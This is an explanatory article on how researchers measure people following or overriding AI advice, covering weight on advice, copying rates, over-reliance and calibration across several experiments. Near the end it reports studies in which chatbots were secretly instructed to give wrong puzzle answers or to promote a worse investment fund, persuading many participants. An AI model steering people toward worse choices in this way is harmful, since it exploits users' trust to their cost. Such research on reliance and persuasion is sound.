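# When people follow an AI's recommendation exactly and when they override it

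## What counts as following an AI's recommendation, and what counts as overriding it?

Many AI systems advise and leave the decision to a person. A program estimates the chance that an X-ray shows pneumonia, or that a card payment is fraudulent, and a radiologist or a bank clerk decides what to do. The AI's recommendation is the answer it shows before the person gives a final answer, and it may be a number, a probability or a choice. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists run experiments on how people use these recommendations, but they do not all count the same thing as following one. A participant who "followed the AI" may have repeated its number exactly, or may only have reached the same verdict.

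*The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which people estimated how likely it was that a face in a photograph belonged to someone over 21. A final answer within one percentage point of the AI's estimate counted as repeating it. If a person would answer 40% alone and the AI's estimate is 80%, then a final answer of 79%, 80% or 81% is exact copying. An answer between 40% and 79% is a partial adjustment towards the AI's estimate. Someone who stays at 40% appears to have ignored it.

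A person overrides an AI when their final answer leads to a different decision from the AI's, regardless of how far apart the two numbers are. With a cut-off at 50%, the AI's 80% implies the decision "over 21", so a person overrides it by ending below 50%. An answer of 65% is neither a copy nor an override, because it is 15 points lower than the AI's number but leads to the same decision. People who rarely repeat an AI's exact numbers may still reach the same decision as the AI in nearly every case.

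Ignoring and overriding can also coincide. The person who stays at 40% does both, whereas someone who started at 60% and stayed there has ignored the guess and agrees with it. Even a large move towards the advice can end in an override. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people judge faces, shown with one of two messages, "More likely Over 21" or "More likely Under 21", and asked for an answer before and after the message. When people started at 10% or lower and the message was "More likely Over 21", their average answer rose from 2.5% to 31.8%. That is a long way to move, and the average is still on the "under 21" side. (Some individuals may have crossed the line, so the average does not give a count of overrides.)

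The cut-off depends on the stakes. A bouncer who could lose a licence for admitting one underage customer may want to be 95% sure that a customer is old enough before letting them in. If an AI puts the probability at 80%, that bouncer follows the AI by turning the customer away and overrides it by letting the customer in.

### When agreement is only coincidence

A numerical answer that matches the AI's can reveal copying because a match is unlikely by chance. If the AI recommends 80, a person picking a whole number from 0 to 100 at random would land within one point of it about 3% of the time. A matching yes-or-no answer is weaker evidence, because a coin toss would agree with the AI half the time. People judging faces would agree more often than that even without seeing the AI's answer, since they look at the same photographs as the AI and tend to find the same faces easy.

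The online appendix by Caplin and colleagues has enough data to estimate how much seeing an AI's guesses increases agreement with it. The AI was right about 76% of the photographs. People who could not see its guesses were right about 70% of the photographs it got right and about 53% of those it got wrong. They therefore agreed with the AI in (0.76 × 0.70) + (0.24 × 0.47), or about 64%, of cases. If human and AI errors had been independent, the figure would have been about 58%. People who did see the guesses agreed with the AI in about 79% of cases. This agreement rate counts every case in which the person's decision matches the AI's, whether or not the AI caused the match. Only about 15 points of the 79% are due to the AI.

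The same is true of tasks other than the age task. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten sets of yes-or-no judgements, on matters from skin lesions to faked videos, with more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. People's own judgement conflicted with the AI's in only about 33% of cases. In the rest, a person could agree with the AI without being influenced by it, which is why *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, warns against treating agreement as a measure of influence. Researchers can avoid this problem by looking only at conflicts. In *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), participants made a yes-or-no choice and received advice only if it contradicted them. When the researchers first tried the task on ten students, none changed an answer that the advice confirmed.

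Numerical matches also need a correction for chance, though a smaller one. In the age-guessing experiment, people who could not see the AI's number still came within a point of it 2% of the time. The rate of chance matches depends on the photographs and on how people use the scale. If both the people and the AI give many answers near 0% or 100%, matches will be common even when people cannot see the AI's answers. Researchers therefore have to measure the rate on the same cases, using people randomly assigned to work without the AI, because those who choose to consult an AI may differ from those who do not. Caplin and colleagues assigned 239 of their 732 participants to work without the AI throughout. This comparison gives only a rate for the group, so it cannot show which of one person's matching answers were copied and which matched by chance.

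Another way to separate influence from coincidence is to vary the advice. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) randomly gave 400 South Korean employees either a risky or a cautious AI-generated pension portfolio. Because the assignment was random, a systematic difference between the groups' final choices must come from the advice. Most employees moved part of the way toward the portfolio they were given, so Choi and colleagues conclude that acceptance or rejection is a poor description of how people used the advice.

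### Weight on advice

A measure of partial movement needs two answers from the same person, one before the advice and one after it. Psychologists then compute the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If the first answer is 40, the advice 80 and the final answer 50, the person has moved 10 of the 40 points available, and the weight is 10/40 = 0.25. A weight of 0 means that the answer did not move, and a weight of 1 that the person adopted the advice in full. For the same first answer and the same advice, the possible outcomes look like this:

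| Final answer | Movement | Decision at a 50% cut-off | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | exact copy | agrees with the AI | 1 |
| 65% | partial adjustment | agrees with the AI | 0.63 |
| 50% | partial adjustment | undecided | 0.25 |
| 45% | partial adjustment | override | 0.13 |
| 40% | none | override | 0 |
| 30% | away from the advice | override | −0.25 |

Weight on advice has an advantage over measuring only how close the final answer is to the AI's. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) point out in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* that a person may end near a model's prediction after a big change of mind or because they started there. Weight on advice differs between these two people even when their final answers are equally close to the prediction.

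Measuring how much an AI's recommendation changes a person's answer requires a first answer to compare with. This rules out many experiments, including the one by Caplin and colleagues, whose participants gave only one answer per photograph. The first answer must also be free of the AI's influence, which can be hard to arrange. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to price New York apartments with the help of a statistical model. In a pilot, participants guessed a price, saw the model's prediction and revised their guess before going on to the next apartment. Those who could see a simple version of the model's formula soon made first guesses that were closer to predictions they had not yet seen, probably because they had learned the formula. In the main experiment, the researchers therefore collected all twelve first guesses before mentioning the model. But asking for a first answer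 may itself change what people do. Participants who could see the formula were better at correcting the model's mistakes in this experiment than in two earlier ones without first guesses. The researchers suspect that pricing the apartments alone had helped them notice the unusual ones.

The formula is also undefined when the first answer equals the advice, because the denominator is zero. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues left such cases out, so their averages cover only cases in which the person's first answer differed from the model's. When the first answer is very close to the advice, a small change can produce a large weight. Someone who goes from 79 to 81 when the advice is 80 has a weight of 2. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, treats the weight as well defined only if the final answer lies between the first answer and the advice, as it did in over 95% of the cases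 in his first study. Some researchers, including Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, use absolute differences in the formula. If the advice is 80, a person who moves away from it, from 40 to 30, then gets the same weight of 0.25 as a person who moves towards it, from 40 to 50.

Advice can also have an effect when its weight is zero. In the six experiments reported in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization* (Schultze, Rakotoarisoa and Schulz-Hardt, 2015), people were especially likely to keep their first answer when the advice was close to it, but the close advice made them more confident that they were right.

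Average weights are especially easy to misread. A mean of 0.5 can result from everyone moving halfway toward the advice, or from half the people copying it and the other half ignoring it. Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of historical events and then showed them other students' estimates. The mean weight on that advice was 0.27, but 58% of the individual weights were between 0 and 0.3, 20% were around the middle, and 22% were between 0.7 and 1. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, found clusters at 0, at 1 and in between in each of three data sets they reanalysed. In their two-step model, a person first declines the advice, adopts it or decides to compromise, and only those who compromise then decide how far to move. People in one of the data sets had given more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from humans, and the difference arose in the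 first step, which the mean alone could not have shown.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

The measures so far don't account for whether the advice was correct. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Overriding incorrect advice is thus a successful correction.

Berger and colleagues measured under-reliance and over-reliance in cases where the person's own judgement conflicted with the AI's. When the AI was right, people adopted its answer 34% of the time, so the under-reliance rate was 66%. When the AI was wrong, they kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, so the over-reliance rate was 20%.

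The measured rate of over-reliance depends on which cases are counted. In the age-guessing data, people who saw the AI's guess were wrong on about 64% of the photographs that the AI got wrong, but people without the AI were wrong on about 47% of the same photographs. The advice therefore accounts for about 17 percentage points, and reporting the full 64% as over-reliance would include mistakes that people would have made anyway.

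Over-reliance and under-reliance also depend on hindsight. If an AI gives its answers with 80% confidence and is right four times in five, a person with nothing else to go on does well to follow it every time. When the AI is wrong, that person has by definition over-relied. Whether following it was sensible depends on what the 80% meant.

### Two meanings of calibration

An AI's predictions are calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event occurs. Of all the faces to which a calibrated AI gives an 80% chance of being over 21, 80% belong to people over 21. Calibrated predictions can still be uninformative. Half the photographs in the age experiment showed people over 21, so an AI that answered 50% every time would have been perfectly calibrated but useless. Calibration also depends on the cases as well as the model. Caplin and colleagues chose their 160 photographs from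 227 suitable ones so that the AI's probabilities would be well calibrated, and the same model might be less well calibrated on other faces.

Personal calibration concerns the human: how close a person's average confidence is to that person's actual accuracy. Confidence here means the probability given to the side the person favours, so an answer of 30% for "over 21" counts as 70% confidence in "under 21". Caplin and colleagues compute

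personal calibration = −|average confidence − share of correct answers|

from answers given without the AI. Zero is the best possible score. It is a separate trait from ability, which is the person's accuracy without the AI. Someone who is right 60% of the time and 60% confident on average scores zero. Someone who is right 80% of the time and 95% confident has more ability and worse personal calibration, with a gap of 15 points. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026), an analysis of 227 radiologists, keeps the two traits apart in the same way.

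Personal calibration is also the laxer standard, because only the averages have to match. Imagine a person who gives half of all answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of those right, and gives the other half with 60% confidence and gets 80% of those right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so the gap is zero, even though neither confidence level matches its own accuracy. The person looking at the photograph has to weigh the AI's 80% against their own 40%. Any rule for combining the two opinions needs both the AI's calibration, which bears on how reliable the 80% is, and the person's, which bears on how reliable the 40% is.

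## How often do people copy an AI's guess exactly?

In the age-guessing experiment, people who could see the AI's guess gave an answer within one percentage point of it 6% of the time, compared with 2% for people who could not see it. Both rates come from a footnote in an October 2024 working paper by Caplin and colleagues. *Management Science* published the article online a year later as *The ABCs of Who Benefits from Working with AI* (Caplin, Deming and colleagues, 2025), and in print in 2026. The publisher's press release, *Want to Improve Worker Performance With AI?* (INFORMS, 2026), reports the same headline results as the working paper, with 732 participants and an average improvement of nearly 7 percentage points in accuracy.

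Participants rarely copied the AI's guess exactly, even though the AI was more accurate than nearly all of them. This may be partly because of what they knew about the AI and how little they would gain by matching its number.

### The age-guessing experiment

Caplin and colleagues recruited 732 US residents through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for money. Each participant judged all 160 photographs by clicking on a slider that ran from 0 to 100. The slider had no starting position, because a marker that began at 50 might have drawn answers towards 50. Participants had 60 seconds per photograph, and the researchers left out the 275 of 117,120 rounds in which someone ran out of time.

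The people in the photographs were between 16 and 19 or between 23 and 26. The researchers knew only the year of each picture, so they left out anyone who might have been 20, 21 or 22. Participants knew that half of the faces belonged to people over 21. To find faces of suitable difficulty, the researchers ran two pilots with 100 people each and discarded photographs that nearly everyone judged correctly, that most people got wrong, or that drew many answers below 1% or above 99%. The 2% rate of chance matches applies to these harder faces, and it would probably be higher for customers at a real bar.

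In the experiment, 493 participants saw the AI's guess in half of the 160 rounds, and another 239 worked alone throughout. The rounds came in eight blocks of 20, and the guess appeared in the second, third, fifth and eighth blocks, an order meant to spread tiredness evenly over rounds with and without it. In those four blocks, the 239 judged the same photographs without a guess. These blocks produced roughly 39,000 answers from people who could see the AI's guess and 19,000 answers about the same faces from people who could not.

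Participants in the larger group first heard of the AI after finishing the first block. The researchers told them that it was more accurate than the average person but less accurate than the most skilled, and that its predictions were calibrated. They offered to explain calibration to anyone who wanted it. This description was true but undersold the AI, whose accuracy would have placed it in the top 6% of people working alone. A participant who felt fairly good at judging ages could reasonably have concluded that the AI was no better than they were. Nothing in the experiment would have corrected that belief, because participants received no feedback on their own answers or the AI's.

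The AI was a neural network that Rasmus Rothe, Radu Timofte and Luc Van Gool had trained to estimate ages from faces and presented in a 2018 article. For each photograph, it gives every possible age a score, and the scores add up to 1. Caplin and colleagues added up the scores for all ages above 21, so if those came to 0.8, participants saw a guess of 80%. The network tended to overestimate ages. Kovach and colleagues, who reused the photographs and the network, report that it correctly classified 83% of the people over 21 but only 70% of those under 21. The experiment is evidence about how people treat an AI that is wrong about one face in four, not about what current models can do. People might copy more from an AI that is nearly always right.

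### What copying was worth

Participants earned $5 for finishing and could win another $5. The computer picked one round at random, and the chance of winning depended on how close the answer in that round was to the truth. In its standard form the rule works as follows, with the truth counted as 1 for someone over 21 and 0 for someone under 21:

chance of winning = 1 − (answer − truth)²

A participant who believes there is a 70% chance that the person is over 21 has, on average, a 79% chance of winning by answering 70%, but only a 70% chance by answering 100%. Honest answers therefore give the best chance of winning. The researchers told participants this but gave few details of the formula, because earlier research had found that detailed explanations can make answers less truthful.

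Under this rule, an answer that misses a person's real belief by five points lowers the chance of winning by 0.05², or a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth about one cent. So someone whom the AI had fully convinced that 80% was right had almost no financial reason to set the slider to 80 rather than 77.

Copying the AI on every photograph would have paid slightly better than ignoring it. Someone who copied a calibrated AI that is right 76% of the time would win the bonus at least 82% of the time. Kovach and colleagues used the same kind of payment rule, and by its formula the median participant's answers before any advice would have won about 73% of the time, compared with 75% for answering 50% to everything. The nine-point gain from copying the AI instead of using the median participant's answers is worth about 45 cents, and only if the computer picks a round in which the AI's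 guess was on the screen.

### How many of the matches were deliberate?

Some of the matches among people who saw the guess must be coincidences as well. Suppose that people copied deliberately in a share c of their answers, and that the rest of their answers matched by chance as often as the answers of people without the AI. Then

c + (1 − c) × 0.02 = 0.06

and c is 0.04 / 0.98, or about 4%. On average, a participant who saw 80 guesses would have copied about three of them and matched one or two more by accident. Caplin and colleagues give both rates in whole percentages, so c could be anywhere from 3% to 5%. It is also an average over people who may have behaved very differently. Twenty participants copying every guess would produce it, and so would all 493 copying about three guesses each.

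Completion times give little evidence that people copied the AI's guess to save effort. According to the online appendix by Caplin and colleagues, the group with the AI took 35 minutes on average and the group without it took 34. These times are a rough measure of effort, since the guess appeared in only half the rounds and the sessions ended with a set of puzzles.

The estimate of 4% may be too high, because it assumes that seeing the guess does not make accidental matches more common. Anyone who moves towards the guess becomes more likely to end within a point of it without meaning to copy it. Take a person who would have answered 78% alone and sees a guess of 80%. If that person splits the difference, the final answer is 79%, which counts as a copy. If everybody moved halfway, everybody who would have been within two points of the guess alone would end within one point of it, and the rate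 of chance matches would roughly double. More generally, if people's unaided answers are spread evenly over the few points around the AI's guess,

chance matches ≈ 2% / (1 − weight on advice)

If everyone gave the AI's guess a weight of 0.5, chance matches would rise to 4% of answers and deliberate copying would fall to about 2%. At a weight of two-thirds, chance matches would reach 6%, which could account for every exact match without any deliberate copying. At 0.27, the average weight that Yaniv's students gave to other students' estimates, deliberate copying would still be a little over 3%.

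The estimate may also be too low because it misses some people who copy the guess but round it. A participant who trusts a guess of 83% but sets the slider to 80% or 85% falls outside the one-point margin. Someone who rounds to the nearest five stays within the margin for six of the guess's ten possible final digits, and someone who rounds to the nearest ten does so for only three. The true share of copiers would be about 7% if they all rounded to the nearest five and about 14% if they all rounded to the nearest ten.

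That much rounding seems unlikely with a slider, on which 83 is about as easy to reach as 80. Kovach and colleagues also used a slider, and their participants' first answers did not cluster at 25%, 50% or 75%. But people using a slider can easily aim at the AI's number and miss by two points, and the payment rule gave them no reason to correct the miss.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's would settle most of this, because it would show who moved to the AI's number and who started there. The *Research Informed Consent Form* for another New York University study, with Caplin as faculty sponsor, describes such a design. Participants judge 160 faces on the same scale, see the AI's estimate after their first guess, and then give a final guess. They also learn the true answer after every round, so their copying rate could differ from that of people who never find out how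 accurate the AI is.

### Agreement without copying

People agreed with the AI far more often than they copied its guess exactly. The online appendix by Caplin and colleagues separates the 44,536 answers where the AI was right from the 13,877 where it was wrong. Seeing the AI's guess raised people's accuracy by 13.6 percentage points, to about 84%, when the AI was right, and lowered it by 17.4 points, to about 36%, when the AI was wrong.

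The agreement rate with the guess on the screen adds the cases in which both were right to those in which both were wrong:

(0.76 × 0.84) + (0.24 × 0.64) ≈ 0.79

or 79%, against 64% for people who could not see the guess. Neither rate appears in the article. Both are calculations from the appendix's table, as are the shares of overrides below.

Exact copying can explain only a small part of the difference of about 15 points. If people copied in 4% of cases, copying could have added at most 4 points to the agreement rate, and only if every copied answer would otherwise have been on the opposite side of 50% from the AI's guess. It probably added 1 or 2 points, because people would have agreed with the AI in most of those cases anyway. The rest of the difference must have come from people who moved towards the AI's guess without copying it exactly.

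Participants gave only one answer per photograph, so it is harder to tell how many changed their minds at all. Kovach and colleagues did record answers before and after the AI's message, and the two were identical in 78.6% of cases. Of their 377 participants, 32 never changed an answer, and another 302 changed at least one but fewer than half. People mostly kept their answers when the message confirmed what they already thought. Among those who started at 90% or higher and read "More likely Over 21", the average answer moved by less than one point.

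People probably leave fewer answers unchanged when the AI's guess is a number. A person who is 95% sure that someone is over 21 has no reason to change their answer on seeing "More likely Over 21", but might lower it to 85% on seeing that the AI's estimate is only 60%. The 78.6% is therefore better read as an upper limit for the experiment by Caplin and colleagues than as an estimate.

### Mistaken overrides and corrections

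If people agreed with the AI in 79% of cases, they overrode it in the other 21%. The appendix's table also makes it possible to work out how often they were right to do so. The calculation gives these shares of all answers:

| Outcome | Without the AI's guess | With the AI's guess |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, person right | 53.3% | 63.7% |
| AI right, person wrong | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| AI wrong, person right | 12.6% | 8.5% |
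| AI wrong, person wrong | 11.1% | 15.3% |

With the guess on the screen, 12.5 of the 21 points were mistakes, in which the person overrode a correct AI. The other 8.5 points were corrections, so about 40% of overrides were right.

This explains why people working with the AI remained less accurate than the AI alone. Every mistaken override loses an answer that the AI had right, and every correction gains one that it had wrong:

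person's accuracy = AI's accuracy − mistaken overrides + corrections

That comes to 76.2 − 12.5 + 8.5, or about 72%. To match the AI, people would have needed to be right in half of their overrides. The 72% is an average, and about a third of the participants did at least as well as the AI. The same equation applies to the experiment by Kovach and colleagues. People's accuracy there rose from 61.8% to 66.2% after they saw the AI's message, but the AI was right 76.3% of the time. Mistaken overrides must therefore have exceeded corrections by about 10 percentage points, compared with 4 here.

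People gave up mistaken disagreements with the AI more readily than correct ones. Seeing the AI's guess reduced mistaken disagreements from 22.9% to 12.5% of all answers, a fall of 45%, and correct disagreements from 12.6% to 8.5%, a fall of a third. This gained about 10 correct answers in every 100 and lost about 4, for a net gain of about 6 points. One possible reason is that people were less sure of their judgement when it was wrong, and so more willing to abandon it. Another is that a calibrated AI is right more often when its guess is far from 50%, and a guess of 95% is more persuasive than one of 55%. The table doesn't show how much each contributed, because it doesn't divide the answers by how confident the person or the AI was.

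All these shares are approximate. Caplin and colleagues give half credit for an answer of exactly 50%, so the calculation counts each such answer as half an agreement and half an override, though it is neither. The effect is probably small, because only 2.5% of first answers in the data from Kovach and colleagues fell between 46% and 50%, and a similar share here would change the 21% by little more than one point. The percentages in the appendix also describe a participant of average skill, so they imply an accuracy of 72.2% with the AI, while the simple average is 72.4%.

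A larger uncertainty is how many of the overrides were real disagreements. Participants reported the probability that a person was over 21, and the 50% cut-off turns those probabilities into decisions afterwards. For half of the photographs, the AI's guess lay between about 23% and 77%, judging by the median confidence that Kovach and colleagues report for the same network. If the AI guesses 55% and the person answers 48%, both are close to undecided, but the answer counts as an override just as it would if the AI guessed 95% and the person answered 5%.

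## How much does following depend on the task and on how the advice is given?

People in the age-guessing experiment ended within a point of the AI's guess only 6% of the time. Other published figures for following an AI range from 37% to 93%, but much of that range comes from researchers counting different things. The 37% is a share of the distance between two pension portfolios. The 93% is the share of puzzle answers that matched a correct chatbot's answer, and many of the people who gave those answers would have solved the puzzle alone.

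### Pension portfolios

Choi and colleagues ran their experiment in spring 2024 with employees aged 35 to 55 whose real workplace pensions also let them choose the investments. Each participant divided an imaginary pension balance among eleven products, from a guaranteed one that had grown by 2.5% in three years to a high-risk one that had grown by 33%. They then saw an AI's portfolio beside their own and entered a final one. A computer simulated its growth until the participant turned 60, and the result determined a bonus of 500 to 30,000 won (up to about $22).

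The researchers gave the same table of products 100 times to each of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o, and used the portfolio each model produced most often. GPT-4 Turbo's portfolio had 60% of the money in high-risk products, and GPT-4o's had 20%. Participants knew that an AI had produced the portfolio they saw, but not which model. People can reasonably differ in how much risk they want, so there was no single right portfolio. The experiment therefore measures how much people changed their choices, but cannot show whether they relied on the AI too much or too little.

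Of the 400 participants, 323 (81%) changed their portfolio, and 95% of those moved towards the AI's. Weight on advice needs a broader definition here because there are eleven numbers instead of one. Choi and colleagues draw a straight line from a person's first portfolio to the AI's and measure how far along it the person moved. The average was 0.51 among people who changed anything and 0.41 among all participants, counting the 77 who changed nothing as zero. Both averages are higher than the 0.27 in Yaniv's study, though the tasks have little in common.

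Although the weight was 0.51, the distance between people's portfolios and the AI's fell by only 21%, rather than about half, because people also made changes that the AI had not suggested. By the researchers' measure, these changes made up nearly half of the average revision. For example, someone might take money out of the guaranteed product, as the AI's portfolio implied, but put it into a fund of their own choosing.

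These figures compare people with their own first attempts, and some people might have revised theirs even without advice. But people were randomly assigned to see either a cautious or a risky AI portfolio, so the difference between the two groups' final choices can be attributed to the advice. On a scale where the cautious portfolio is 0 and the risky one is 1, the groups' average final positions would have been 1 apart if everyone had adopted the portfolio they saw, and about equal if everyone had ignored it. They were 0.37 apart, give or take about 0.07, which means 37% of the difference between the two portfolios carried over to people's final choices. People's changes were also unrelated to the portfolio the other group saw, so they were responding to the specific advice they received.

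Choi and colleagues don't report how many people adopted the AI's portfolio outright, but their averages imply a rough upper limit of a fifth. Someone who copies all eleven percentages reduces the distance between their portfolio and the AI's to zero. If a fifth of participants had done so from a typical starting distance, they would account for the whole 21% fall in average distance, and everyone else would on average have ended no closer to the AI's portfolio than they began. But most people who revised moved only part of the way, so the true share of copiers is probably well below a fifth.

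Participants followed the AI less when they wrongly believed that their own first portfolio was better. After their final choice, 27% of participants said that their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and a lower risk than the AI's, but this was true for only 3% of participants. Those who wrongly believed it moved 14% of the way to the AI's portfolio, compared with 26% for everyone else. They changed their portfolios just as much as other people, but less of the change was in the AI's direction. Since the question came after the decision, some of them may have been justifying their choice.

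### Keeping, adopting and compromising

People who receive AI advice keep their own answer, adopt the AI's or compromise, the three responses that Himmelstein and Budescu describe. The proportions vary greatly between tasks. In the pension experiment, 19% of people kept their first portfolio and most of the others compromised, with a median weight on advice of 0.52 among those who revised. In the experiment by Kovach and colleagues, participants saw only a verbal message and kept 79% of their answers.

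One reason is that a portfolio, unlike a verbal message, almost never simply confirms what a person already thinks. The size of the disagreement also matters, but in a more complicated way. Fu and Hanaki (2024), in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers*, asked students to estimate what share of a news article was written by a human rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4 or from other participants and could revise their own. They gave GPT-4's estimates more weight than their peers'.

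Like Himmelstein and Budescu, Fu and Hanaki separated the decision to use the advice from the decision about how far to move. When the advice was far from a student's first answer, the student was more likely to use it, but those who did moved a smaller fraction of the way toward it. The first finding matches that of Schultze and colleagues. The two effects can cancel out, so the average weight on advice may be the same for small and large disagreements even though people mostly keep their first answer when the disagreement is small and mostly compromise when it is large.

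The type of adviser mattered in both steps. Students gave more weight to estimates from GPT-4 and linguists than to those from other students. They relied on GPT-4 more than on linguists in the main experiment, but less in a later one. Fu and Hanaki attribute this reversal to changing beliefs about how well AI can detect AI-written text, so a ranking of advisers may not hold from one year to the next.

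People can partly follow a recommendation only when the answer can be adjusted by degrees. They can move a percentage or a pension balance halfway toward the AI's recommendation, but they have to pick one answer when choosing between two funds or answering a trivia question. Researchers then have to count someone who was half convinced as either following the AI or not. This alone would make following look more like all or nothing when the advice comes from a chatbot, because chatbots usually answer in complete sentences rather than numbers on a scale.

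### Ready-made answers from a chatbot

A complete answer also saves people the work of finding one. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) of the Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny. They tested for it with seven puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

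In the first of three experiments, 121 people solved the puzzles alone and 238 had a chat window with GPT-4o next to each puzzle. Hidden instructions made the chatbot randomly give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. Using the chat was optional, and people opened it on a little over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed correct answers 92.7% of the time and wrong answers 79.8%.

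The 79.8% is a rate of matching answers among people who had asked for help, and it overstates the chatbot's influence. The wrong answers were ones that people often give unaided, and the group without a chatbot got only 45.8% of the puzzles right. That group makes a better estimate possible. When the chatbot had a wrong answer ready, people with access to it got 31.5% right, a loss of 14.3 points. This average includes the puzzles on which they never opened the chat. If the unopened chat window had no effect, the whole loss came from the 52.8% of puzzles on which they did open it:

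loss when the chat was open = 14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 points

When people asked for an answer and got a wrong one, they followed it about 80 times in 100, and in about 27 of those cases they would otherwise have been right. The same calculation for correct answers gives a gain of 25.2 / 0.544, or about 46 points, so correct advice helped more often than wrong advice hurt. The chatbot raised average accuracy from 46% to about 51% even though roughly half of its answers were wrong, because it was still a little better at these puzzles than the participants were. It raised their confidence more, from 65% to 77%.

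By the same calculation, people who opened the chat would have solved about 46% of the puzzles alone. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered that by 27 percentage points, so people missed nearly 60% of the puzzles they would have got right. In the ten data sets that Berger and colleagues pooled, people who had a correct answer of their own abandoned it for the AI's wrong one only 20% of the time. Those people had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, whereas Shaw and Nave's participants could open the chat before thinking about the puzzle at all. The participants who opened it were also presumably those who most wanted help. Either difference could explain the gap, as could the puzzles themselves.

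### When the chatbot is nearly always wrong

A high rate of following is hard to criticise when the advice is usually good. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, avoided this problem by choosing questions that their chatbot, StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. They asked 3,132 people in five experiments about small visual details in films, such as the hairstyle of a character in *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. Stronger models often answered most of the questions correctly when the researchers tried them, so the experiments show how people respond to wrong advice, not how often chatbots give it.

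Participants could always decline to answer. In the first two experiments, people without the chatbot declined 36% and 44% of the time, and people who could consult it declined 6% and 3% of the time. In the last experiment the chatbot's answer appeared automatically beside each question. When no money depended on the answers, the results were as follows:

| | Declined | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
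| Without the chatbot's answer | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| With the chatbot's answer | 1% | 7% | 92% |

The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns. They also give a range for how many people accepted the chatbot's wrong answer. If everyone who was wrong was repeating the chatbot, 92% accepted its answer. If the 38% who would have been wrong anyway made their own mistakes, only the other 54% did. The acceptance rate was therefore probably between 54% and 92%, which is consistent with the 80% that Shaw and Nave observed.

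Most of the people whom the chatbot misled would otherwise have declined to answer. Experiments that require an answer cannot measure this harm, because people with no idea have to guess anyway, and guessing the same as the AI does no extra harm. But the chatbot also misled people who would have answered correctly. The share of right answers fell from 27% to 7%, a drop of about three-quarters.

Whether people had asked for the advice made little difference. In an otherwise identical experiment, they had to click to see the chatbot's answer, and without money at stake they did so for an average of 5.3 of the 6 questions. They declined to answer 2% of the time and were right 11% of the time, compared with 1% and 7% when the chatbot's answer appeared automatically.

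### A chatbot that promotes one of two funds

Chatbots can also argue for a choice, and a company that runs one may prefer a particular choice. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, built an investment decision with a clear right answer that few people would see at a glance. Participants first decided how much to invest in each of six periods and then picked one of two funds that tracked the same index. One fund took 2 units from each payment and 9% of the final value. The other took 6 units and 3%. The final value is proportional to

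(payment − commission) × (1 − percentage fee)

For someone investing 45 units per period, this gives 43 × 0.91 = 39.1 for the first fund and 39 × 0.97 = 37.8 for the second. For someone investing 100 units, it gives 89.2 and 91.2. The first fund is better below about 67 units and the second above that, regardless of how the index performs.

Of the 300 investors without advice, 63.7% chose the better of two funds. Another 600 had to exchange at least one message with a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, which the researchers had instructed to promote one of the funds, chosen at random. The share of investors who chose the better fund was 87.2% when the chatbot promoted it and 34.4% when the chatbot promoted the worse one. In a test without the instruction to promote a fund, the model identified the better one 99% of the time.

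These percentages are shares of correct choices, and they are easier to compare when converted to the share of people each chatbot persuaded. Without advice, about 36 in 100 investors chose the worse fund. The chatbot that promoted the better fund reduced this to 13, so it persuaded about 65% of the people who would have chosen the worse one. The chatbot that promoted the worse fund persuaded about 46% of the people who would have chosen the better one. People resisted bad advice somewhat more than good advice, even though both came from the same model and were equally fluent.

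Human advisers won over fewer investors than the chatbot did, whether they were promoting the better fund or the worse one. The researchers paid 600 other participants a commission if their investor chose the fund they were promoting. By the same conversion, these advisers won over about 45% of investors when their fund was the better one and 23% when it was the worse one. Professional financial advisers did better than the amateurs but worse than the chatbot. Greubel and colleagues suggest that the chatbot's arguments were more persuasive, because GPT-5 mini gave its transcripts higher scores for persuasiveness than the human ones. This is weak evidence, because the same model had written the chatbot's advice.

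### How much wrong advice costs in different tasks

One measure available for all of these tasks is the share of right answers lost when people have access to wrong advice. It compares separate groups of people, so it excludes agreement that would have happened without the advice.

| Task and form of advice | Right without advice | Right with wrong advice | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
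| Ages of faces, percentage shown (Caplin and colleagues) | 53% | 36% | 33% |
| Puzzles, chatbot on request (Shaw and Nave) | 46% | 32% | 31% |
| Funds, human adviser (Greubel and colleagues) | 64% | 49% | 23% |
| Funds, chatbot (Greubel and colleagues) | 64% | 34% | 46% |
| Film details, answer shown (Marcoccia and colleagues) | 27% | 7% | 74% |

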